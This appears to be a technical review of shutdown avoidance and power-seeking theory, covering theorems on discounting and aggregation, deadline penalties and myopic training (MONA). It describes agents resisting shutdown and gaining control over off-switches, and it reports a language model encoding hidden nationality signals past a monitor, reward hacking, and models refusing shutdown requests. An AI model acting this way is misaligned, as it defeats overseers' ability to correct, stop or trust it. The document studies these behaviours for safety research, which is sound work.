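In the three-round game, an agent that wins its first toss of the golden coin has $11 and tosses it again. If it loses the second toss, it still has $1 for the last one, in which it can win $10 but lose only $1. Someone who had to cover the agent's unpaid losses would gain $0.25 on average from this plan, compared with $3 if the agent chose the silver coin every time.

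An agent that chooses silver in all ten rounds ends with $11. If it chooses the golden coin first, half the time it loses all its money and the chance to play the nine later rounds. Otherwise it has $11 and can add $9 in those rounds, so it averages $10 across both outcomes. Silver is the better first choice whenever there are more than eight rounds.

Discounting has a similar effect to a deadline. If the game never ends, the agent starts with the golden coin when γ is below 0.875 and with the silver coin when γ is above it. A designer who lowers γ to make an agent less resistant to shutdown may therefore give it a reason to gamble with losses that other people will bear.

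The assistant takes longer to become cautious. Suppose its budget is close to zero and the later rounds are worth V. The extreme answer is worth about 9.5 + 0.95V and asking for detail is worth 1 + V, so asking is better once V exceeds 170, which takes about 24 rounds at 7 each. But this ignores that a satisfied user adds 10 to the budget and a neutral one adds only 1, which makes the extreme answer attractive for longer. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer between 100 and 200 rounds.

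With a long horizon, the assistant asks for detail until its budget exceeds about 20, then gives moderate answers. While it asks, it gives up 6 points of expected reward per round to make sure the user doesn't leave. This is shutdown avoidance by the definition used here, and it comes from the second term of the value.

A person may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for, so the agent gambles when the person would want it to be careful. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how much longer the agent's horizon must be before it chooses a safer action. The extra time is roughly proportional to the value of continuing divided by how much the safer action raises the chance of survival.

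### Why a heavier penalty fails

Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user does not discourage the extreme answer. With a budget of 10, a reward of −1,000,000 counts as −10, just as −100 does, so the extreme answer is still worth 9. Raising the reward for a satisfied user strengthens the incentive to give the extreme answer, because that answer is the most likely to satisfy the user.

A designer can instead reward an alternative. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that this can always steer the agent away from an outcome if another action shares no possible outcomes with the action that risks that outcome. Asking for detail meets this condition because it always leads to a neutral user. If the reward for a neutral user rises from 1 to more than 9, the assistant will ask for detail in the last round. The user then gets a question worth 1 instead of a moderate answer worth 7 on average.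 With the same bonus in every round, the assistant might never answer, so the bonus should depend on the budget and the time left.

According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the worst outcome at low budgets. This claim is slightly too strong. Only the moderate answer can leave the user dissatisfied but not *very* dissatisfied, so a positive reward for that outcome would make the moderate answer best in the last round. However, this would reward the assistant for leaving its user dissatisfied.

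Another approach is to penalise ruin separately from the budget. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) gives the agent an objective with an adjustable weight on avoiding ruin. Suppose the designer subtracts a fixed amount whenever the assistant's budget reaches zero. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant asks for detail if the penalty is above 160 and still chooses the extreme answer if it is smaller. It never chooses the moderate answer, whatever the penalty, and that answer is twice as likely as the extreme one to end the run. The penalty is the same for a loss of 20 as for a loss of 100 if either would use up the budget.

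If the designer controls how the agent's returns are calculated, a more direct solution is to count the final loss in full, even though the run ends there. The three answers are then worth 1, 7 and 4.5 in the last round, so the assistant gives the moderate one. With more rounds left, it would still have a reason to protect its budget, because it earns nothing after the user leaves.

### Language models and the two coins

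The theorems assume a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. The model leaves out learning, and the agent can fail only by running out of budget. Real agents may have several resources, and running out of computing time, for example, may have nothing to do with low rewards.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. Three of them (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other two (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) were not. In the prompt, the researchers gave each model a budget of $1, told it to maximise expected returns and asked for its first choice.

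With ten rounds, every model chose silver. With three, the reasoning models chose the golden coin and the other two chose silver. The reasoning models chose silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly without thinking. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models need enough reasoning to exploit limited liability. They present the results as qualitative and leave a proper experiment for later work.

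The written answers only partly support that interpretation. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the clipped losses correctly, while Claude chose the golden coin without a full calculation and described a loss as leaving it at −$9. In the ten-round game, Gemini made the right choice but counted losses in full, a method that would have favoured silver in the three-round game too. The prompt also specified that play stops when the money runs out, but not who pays the rest of a $10 loss. If the player would owe the remaining $9, silver is the right choice, so some of the difference may come from how the models interpreted the rules.

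Studies with newer models don't show a general tendency to gamble when resources are low. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually became more careful when their own resources were scarce. Claude, DeepSeek and Xiaomi's model became more cautious overall. GPT-5.4 kept taking part in uncertain opportunities but was less willing to increase the risk, and Gemini hardly changed. The theory predicts caution when the budget is small and plenty of time is left, so these results don't rule out gambling just before a deadline.

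An agent also has to know that the deadline is near, or it may not gamble when gambling would help. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated well under a limit on the number of turns, but often failed to reach agreement in time when the researchers stated a limit in seconds only at the start. Showing the remaining time at every turn helped, and repeatedly telling the models that time was short, without giving numbers, helped more.

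### Banks with little left to lose

Economists call a last risky attempt to avoid bankruptcy "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a bank has assets of 102 and owes its depositors 100. It can make a bet that gains 10 or loses 12 with equal probability. The bet loses 1 on average, but the owners either gain 10 or lose only their 2, for an average gain of 4. If the bet fails, the depositors or their insurer lose the other 10. Robert Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price however far its value falls, and that taking more risk makes this option more valuable to the bank.

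Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, tested whether American banks close to failure behave this way. They studied two periods that each included a banking crisis, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They counted a bank as distressed in a quarter if it was in the bottom tenth for both equity relative to assets and a standard measure of its distance from default. Banks were distressed in 4.1% of the quarterly observations in the first period and 3.1% in the second.

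On average, distressed banks became more cautious. Their ratio of equity to assets rose over the following year, by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis and by less during one. They closed branches, cut dividends and raised new equity, and their earnings became less volatile. Even banks that later failed had been shrinking their assets, but they lost equity faster than they could replace it.

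Some banks may have gambled despite these averages, or taken risks that didn't appear in the accounts. Limited liability may also have made the banks less cautious than they would otherwise have been. The study also doesn't establish that the banks were cautious because they wanted to survive. A bank's licence is worth more if the bank can expect years of profits, which corresponds to the second term of the agent's value, but regulators also press weak banks to reduce risk.

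The effect of limited liability is easier to see when the law changes who pays for losses. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of those who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their equity and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital in the depression that began in 1873.

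In economic models of managers, the prospect of future income can outweigh the temptation to gamble. *Risk Aversion with Nothing to Lose* (Pegoraro, 2024) gives conditions under which a risk-neutral manager who will lose the job below some threshold takes as little risk as possible near it. *High‐Water Marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) models hedge fund managers who get a share of new profits but don't pay for losses. With no fixed end date, even a risk-neutral manager limits the fund's risk, because a large loss would reduce future pay.

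In a related model, *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* (Drechsler, 2014) found that managers respond to losses by reducing risk if investors are quick to withdraw their money, management fees are high or the managers have poor alternatives. Otherwise, they gamble. *Tournament behavior in hedge funds* reports that real managers are less likely to increase risk after poor results if their fund is in little immediate danger of closing or if they have a lot of their own money in it.

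## What the power-seeking and shutdown theorems assume about time

How much reward an agent will give up to stay on depends on how much it expects to receive later. The limit of γ/(1 − γ) for a discounted sum, for instance, assumes a reward of 1 at every later step. Some researchers have tried to show, without assuming particular rewards, that agents resist shutdown. Their theorems still make assumptions about time, and the best-known result on shutdown covers only agents that maximise a long-run average.

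### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. To find the power of a state s, one takes a range of reward functions, calculates the best discounted return from s under each, and averages:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

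V*(s, γ) is the best discounted return from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average per step, so power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that leads only to itself has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The discount factor γ affects neither value, but it does matter if the agent has to return to the first state after each visit to the second. Its power is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

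These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If the only function in the range rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that hold for "most" reward functions, whatever the starting range.

### The swap behind "most"

In their main example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with two places. In the right-hand room it can stay in either place forever. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the reward of each place on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

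Rearranging one reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every such set, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. The count gives each reward function in a set equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

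The shutdown results use the long-run average reward, which depends only on where the agent settles. If a reward function makes the shutdown state the best place to settle, swapping that state's reward with the reward of another state where the agent could settle makes the other state best. So for most reward functions, the agent does at least as well by settling somewhere other than shutdown.

The result concerns where the agent settles, not which states it passes through on the way. A robot may cross the middle of a room without idling there forever. But it can't leave the shutdown state, so if it tends not to settle there, it tends not to enter. In Pac-Man, a player who moves into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can settle in any of thousands of other places. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few of them resemble the game's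 own score.

Shutdown in this model is a state whose reward repeats forever, rather than the end of the list of rewards or a run of zeros, and a rearrangement can assign it any reward. If a designer instead fixes the reward for shutdown at 0 and makes all the others negative, the agent seeks shutdown, as the sign rule implies. Such a reward function is consistent with the theorem because it falls in the minority that the theorem allows for.

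### Which results need γ = 1

| Result | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| A state whose options include a relabelled copy of another state's options has at least as much power, for most reward functions | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| An action that keeps more options open, in the same sense, is at least as likely to be optimal | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| A state from which the agent can settle in more ways has at least as much power, for most reward functions | γ = 1 |
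| Optimal policies tend to settle in larger sets of places and to avoid shutdown | Long-run average |
| Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Conjecture, for γ close to 1 |

The results for every γ require the copy to match the original step for step, so a delay can break the match. Suppose an agent can shut down now or walk along a corridor to a hall with nine rooms, where it has to choose one room and stay forever. (This example isn't from the paper.) The shutdown state gives its reward from the next step on, but no room can, because the agent has to walk the corridor first. The results for every γ therefore don't apply to this choice, but the result for the long-run average still does.

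The next table shows how often shutdown is the better choice if each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The comparison includes only rewards from the next step on.

| Aggregation | Corridor of one step | Corridor of four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | 30% | 48% |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 14% | 24% |
| Long-run average | 10% | 10% |
| Maximum | 9% | 7% |
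| Minimum | 51% | 80% |

With a corridor of one step, a discounting agent shuts down if the reward for shutdown is higher than (1 − γ)y + γz, where y is the reward in the corridor and z the reward in the best room. Since y averages 0.5 and z averages 0.9, the agent shuts down with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ, which is one half at γ = 0.

For a discounting agent, shutdown can also be better under most arrangements of the rewards. Suppose the 15 states in the version with the longer corridor have the rewards −1, −100, −10,000 and so on, in any order. At γ = 0.9, the worst reward on either route determines which route is better. The route to the rooms includes four corridor states and a room, so it usually contains the worst reward. Shutdown is therefore better in about 80% of the arrangements, compared with 10% under the long-run average. Large enough gaps between the rewards have the same effect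 for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the result on shutdown doesn't extend to any fixed discount factor below 1.

A weaker version carries over to γ close to 1. For any one reward function in a finite environment, policies that are optimal for every γ close enough to 1 also maximise the long-run average. If shutdown gives a strictly lower average than some alternative, a sufficiently patient agent will avoid it, but how patient it has to be depends on the rewards. Turner and colleagues similarly prove that an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. They leave the link between optimal behaviour at γ = 1 and at γ just below 1 to future work.

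An action that leads to a state with more power can also be less likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power measures how good the agent's best option is on average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often that action is best.

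### Maxima, minima and other decision rules

All of these theorems concern optimal policies for a discounted sum or a long-run average. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended them to a wide range of "parametrically retargetable" procedures, whose choices can be redirected by changing their parameters. Useful training methods often have this property, so the tendency to seek power doesn't require perfect optimisation. The extension also sets a lower limit on the tendency's strength, which rises with the amount of power at stake.

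This widens the class of decision-makers but doesn't show what happens when an agent scores a run by its best or worst step. Nobody appears to have proved a counterpart of the shutdown result for the maximum or the minimum. For simple deterministic environments, though, we can work out what form such a result could take.

The swap works for the undiscounted maximum. If immediate shutdown is strictly best, its reward is higher than any the agent could reach by continuing. Swapping that reward with the reward of any state the agent can reach by continuing makes continuing strictly best. Shutdown therefore can't be strictly best under more reward assignments than continuing is, and in the corridor example it is best only when its reward is the highest. But an agent that maximises its largest reward only has to visit its favourite state, rather than stay there as it would to maximise the long-run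 average. After that visit, shutdown scores as well as any other option.

The corresponding claim is false for an agent that maximizes its minimum reward. Any state on the way to the rooms could have a low reward, so a longer corridor makes shutdown more attractive. With four corridor steps, shutdown is better in 80% of the arrangements of rewards. In a deterministic environment, this share is the same for any set of distinct rewards, not just random numbers between 0 and 1, because only their order determines which option has the higher minimum.

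### Giving up 50 facts to prevent shutdown

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) derives resistance to shutdown from general conditions on an agent's preferences instead of by counting reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Under the six conditions of his first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. According to his second theorem, useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length. If each run contains between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent with complete and transitive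 preferences can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because a short run that is as good as one long run must be better or worse than every other long run.

Neither theorem shows that the agent would accept a loss to influence the button. The third does. It represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, which Thornley calls a utility and which plays the part of a reward. Its premises are:

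- **Option set independence.** The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Pareto indifference.** Two runs are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
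- **Patience.** Starting from a plan with utility i at one step and j at a later one, the agent would like to lose e at the earlier step in return for ke at the later one. It would dislike gaining e at the earlier step and losing le at the later one.

The proof compares the original plan with a run that has the same utility i and then ends in shutdown before the later step. By completeness, the agent finds at least one of the two at least as good as the other. If the original plan is at least as good as the shutdown run, then the improved plan, with i − e and then j + ke, is strictly better than the shutdown run, so the agent would lose e to prevent shutdown. If the shutdown run is at least as good as the original plan, then it is strictly better than the worsened plan, with i + e and then j − le, so the agent would forgo e to cause shutdown.

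In Thornley's example, the agent prefers discovering no facts at step one and 101 at step two over discovering 50 at step one and none at step two. It is also indifferent between shutting down right after discovering the 50 facts and shutting down one step later with no new facts. It must then prefer getting 101 facts at step two over getting 50 at step one and shutting down, so it will give up the 50 facts to prevent shutdown at step two. An agent that maximises a discounted sum has these preferences whenever 101γ is greater than 50, so when γ is above about 0.495. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts.

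The theorem is weaker than the example may suggest, because in the general proof the agent that loses e also gets the extra ke later. The theorem doesn't show that the agent would accept losing e merely to keep the future it already had.

More patient agents accept smaller values of k and l. For neighbouring steps, a discounting agent needs both to be above 1/γ, which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. Thornley concludes that patience makes agents more useful but harder to shut down. He thinks training agents to be impatient is promising, but only if interfering with the button always requires an agent to give up more than it is willing to lose.

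The theorem doesn't cover an agent that maximizes long-run average utility. Moving utility between two steps never changes this average, so the agent is indifferent to every such trade and doesn't meet the patience condition. Yet if utility is zero at every step after shutdown and the agent expects a positive average otherwise, it will give up any finite amount of utility to avoid shutdown.

### Testing the premises on the best and worst step

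The maximum and the minimum both satisfy the first four premises. Each gives every run a single number, so the agent can compare any two runs consistently, whatever else is available. Runs with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown also get the same number. Patience holds for the maximum only when the later step is the run's only peak, and for the minimum only when it is the run's only low point.

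The table gives one case of each, with e = 2 and k = l = 1. The numbers in brackets are the scores.

| | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1, 5 (5) | 5, 1 (1) |
| Lose 2 now, gain 2 later | −1, 7 (7) | 3, 3 (3) |
| Gain 2 now, lose 2 later | 3, 3 (3) | 7, −1 (−1) |
| Shutdown after the first step, list ends | 1 (1) | 5 (5) |
| Shutdown after the first step, zeros follow | 1, 0, 0, … (1) | 5, 0, 0, … (0) |

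The agent that maximises its largest reward prefers the improved plan to shutdown, 7 against 1, so it gives up 2 to prevent shutdown. If the list ends at shutdown, the agent that maximises its smallest reward prefers shutdown to the improved plan, 5 against 3. It also prefers shutdown to the plan that starts with 7, so it gives up 2 at the first step to be shut down before it receives the −1. If zeros follow shutdown, it prefers the improved plan, 3 against 0, but still prefers shutdown to the worsened plan.

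Thornley's theorem therefore applies to both aggregations, but its conclusion that agents will prevent *or* cause shutdown covers opposite behaviours. The theorem also doesn't apply once the agent's best or worst step has passed.

The same difference appears in the facts example. An agent that counts only its best step prefers 101 facts at step two to 50 at step one, so it gives up the 50 to prevent shutdown. An agent that counts only its worst step scores both plans at 0, because each includes a step with no facts. If steps after shutdown aren't counted, this agent prefers to collect the 50 facts and be shut down.

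### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results like those of Turner and colleagues don't support fears of a catastrophe, which rest on the claim that many AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems show at most that agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown, and it is only a conjecture that this would lead them to take resources from others. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could use it for good ends, such as saving the whales.

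Another objection is that the number of states may be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the swap argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could neutralise dangerous agents by offering them Dreamland. More plausibly, an agent would value all those similar states alike, because rewards usually depend on features that many states share, which makes most rearrangements of rewards unlikely. In that case, the argument that agents avoid a single shutdown state also loses force.

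Thorstad also objects that we learn little about any actual agent from rearrangements of its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a mathematical counterpart with those values swapped. But neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random, so the counterpart's existence doesn't show that this person could easily have become a robber, or that adding more crimes to the list would make that more likely.

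Thorstad summarises the theorems as ranking shutdown below entering either room at every discount factor. That is too strong, because the agent must pass through a doorway before it can settle in a room, just as it must pass through the corridor in the earlier example. A footnote in the paper traces the relevant passage to Turner's undiscounted result. The three objections don't depend on this point.

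Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good reward functions and that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. They still worry that reward functions without power-seeking incentives may be hard to specify. That is an empirical claim about training, and counting rearrangements of reward functions can't establish it.

Thorstad's other paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), discusses Thornley's first theorem. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers to drop it when told to. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. A request also suggests that continuing may lead to a disaster the agent hasn't foreseen, so an agent that cares about the outcome might then want to be shut down.

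Thorstad doesn't discuss the third theorem, but part of the objection applies to it. Under Pareto indifference, two runs are equally good if they have the same utilities and shutdown times, even if the agent obeyed a request in one and defied it in the other. An agent that respects requests for their own sake violates this premise. The second part of the objection doesn't affect the theorem's logic, because new evidence changes what the agent expects, not how it ranks complete runs.

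Thornley argues against proposals of this kind that an agent trained not to interfere with its shutdown button might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. Its aversion might also be too weak when a large gain is at stake. Thorstad answers that this matters for catastrophes only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause one after an urgent warning, which nobody has shown. Both points seem sound. The theorems identify which preferences lead an agent to resist shutdown, but not whether training produces them. Thornley instead proposes giving up completeness by training agents to be neutral about how long they run.

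A 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad also criticises, has the same gap between theorem and training. Krakovna and Kramar apply the swap to a trained agent in a new situation. If the agent prefers shutdown and γ is high enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can keep returning to makes it prefer to avoid shutdown. To predict behaviour, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad objects that, by this reasoning, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes could be as likely as not to steal an albino one.

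*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models sometimes fail to comply with shutdown requests. The models' stated reasons ranged from doubts about the request to a wish to finish the task. A test can separate the effect of temporal aggregation from these other causes only if it changes the models' training.

### Power without rewards at each step

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption of a discounted sum. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility, but it can assign any utilities to the final outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes.

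If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. Whatever the agent's utilities, the best lottery in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller set, and for some utilities it is strictly better. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set and would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it.

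An agent that maximises the expected value of its largest or smallest reward fits this framework if each outcome is a complete list of rewards. The first half of the proof applies, so a larger set of lotteries is never worse for the agent. The claim about likelihood doesn't automatically carry over, because Tarsney assumes that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is possible. If utility is the largest reward, two lists with the same largest reward must have the same utility.

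When applying the result to survival, Tarsney supposes, as an idealisation, that an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. This holds for an agent that sums its rewards if idling earns 0 per step. But suppose an agent maximises its smallest reward, has received only positive rewards so far, and its list of rewards ends at shutdown. Idling would add a 0 to the list and lower its score, so survival doesn't include everything shutdown offers. Maximising the minimum can therefore favour shutdown even though survival keeps more actions available.

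Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose, which limits any argument of this type. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first option, because its chance of getting an outcome it likes is then 1 rather than 11/12. If it likes only one outcome, it prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome rather than 1/9. Neither option therefore counts as more powerful without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

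Tarsney, answering an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, accepts that existing theorems rely on narrow assumptions but thinks they contain an important truth. Those assumptions matter less if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which would be useful for almost any goal. But in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the theory may predict very little. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents will have random goals, but notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

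An agent can seek power in this sense without taking it from anyone. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

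## Time limits, short-sighted training and indifference to length

Lowering the discount factor makes an agent less resistant to shutdown, but it also makes the agent give less weight to distant harm. Some researchers have looked for narrower changes, such as giving the agent a deadline, leaving long-term judgement to an overseer, or training the agent to have no preference between long and short runs.

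### A penalty for running past the deadline

Suppose a laundry robot can earn between 0 and 1 at each of T steps. If it is still running after step T, it receives a penalty of K × T, where K is greater than 1. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of design a shutdown timer.

A policy that is certain to shut the robot down on time scores at least 0. A policy that leaves it running late with probability p scores at most T − p × K × T, which is negative whenever p is above 1/K. So if the robot can be sure of shutting down on time, its best policy runs late with probability at most 1/K. With T = 10 steps and K = 100, the penalty is 1,000 and the probability of running late is at most 1%.

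Without the penalty, an agent whose rewards stop counting at step T would be indifferent to shutdown from then on and might keep running. Because the penalty has a fixed date, like Strotz's calendar-date weights, the agent is also time-consistent. It has no reason to reset its own clock, because its current scoring would still penalize the late running that followed.

Before the deadline, the robot is an ordinary summing agent, so it still gives up reward to avoid an early shutdown. It also seeks resources that would increase its reward before the deadline. A robot with ten minutes gains nothing from a plan to take over the world that takes a day. But if it could secure itself against interruption in two minutes, a fifth of its folding time, it would do so whenever the chance of immediate shutdown was otherwise more than 20%.

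The deadline also applies only to the robot itself. If the robot builds a successor without a deadline, it incurs no penalty for what the successor does. It may even have a reason to build one, because a long-lived successor could gather resources and later pay another agent for helping to fold laundry now. The same kind of trade could lead the robot to take part in the plans of any long-lived agent that offers help today.

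Uncertainty about the time causes a different problem. With a penalty of 1,000, reducing the chance of running late by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 1 unit, as much as one step of perfect folding. A robot that has finished its laundry but can't be sure of the time, or that its shutdown will work, may spend its remaining steps gaining control over whatever could switch it off properly afterwards. A larger K makes the guarantee stronger, but it also makes these precautions more valuable. A smaller K helps only if taking precautions reduces the robot's other rewards, which it doesn't when the robot has nothing else to do.

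An operator can't trigger the timer on request either, so any attempt to stop the robot early faces the same resistance as before. Operators could use very short limits and decide after each run whether to start another. Thornley and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because there may be no limit long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

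*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shortens the horizon to a single step. Training ignores all later rewards, as it would at γ = 0, and scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

An agent trained only on immediate rewards would behave like any agent with a very low discount factor, handing in its project at step 1 and taking the risky plan in the gambling test. An overseer's approval can correct this. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, choosing the best single step every time would also be the best long-run policy.

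The one-step horizon matters in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, where an agent that added up estimates of relative value over many steps stayed at the means forever. With the original rewards, an overseer who knew the relative values would rate moving on to the goal about 11 points above staying, so an agent that considers only the present step would move on. That agent also repeats the overseer's mistakes, so it never hands in the project if the overseer always thinks it needs one more step of polishing.

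The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that need at least two steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it. They use a causal model to prove that a one-step agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a bad action look good.

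In their first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. One-step training used the same rewards and produced a lower measured reward but better code. The researchers had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it already solved such problems too well to show improvement. They think this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

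The second experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. Gemini first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from that version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, Gemini scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Gemini had conveyed nationality through tone, in one case describing a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. With one-step training, Gemini scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing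 the nationalities made no difference.

This is good evidence that training across both steps can teach a model to pass itself hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and Gemini still hid the information. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

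The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent can push in both, and the reward for the second offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. A one-step agent with good approval pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking.

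### What the overseer can't foresee

The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because a summary still received more approval if its tone steered the frozen model towards the right answer. Overseers therefore have to base approval on what they expect an action to achieve, without looking at its actual result.

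The method also loses performance here. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance, so one-step training probably wouldn't have produced it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest delegating the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, which might recognise more good plans. But traders might also notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted the agent to earn it that way.

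One-step training doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns memorised answers. A designer therefore has to keep each step small enough to judge, which may be hard if an agent can do serious damage in one step. The model may also have picked up long-term aims elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

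In the shutdown test, the agent disables the switch only if the overseer rates disabling it more than c above leaving it alone, where c is the reward the agent would lose by disabling it. An overseer who wants the switch to work can prevent this, provided they recognise what the agent is doing.

### No preference between long and short runs

The theorem on the tradeoff between patience and shutdownability assumes that the agent either prefers one of two runs or finds them exactly equally good. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops this assumption. Its proposed agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

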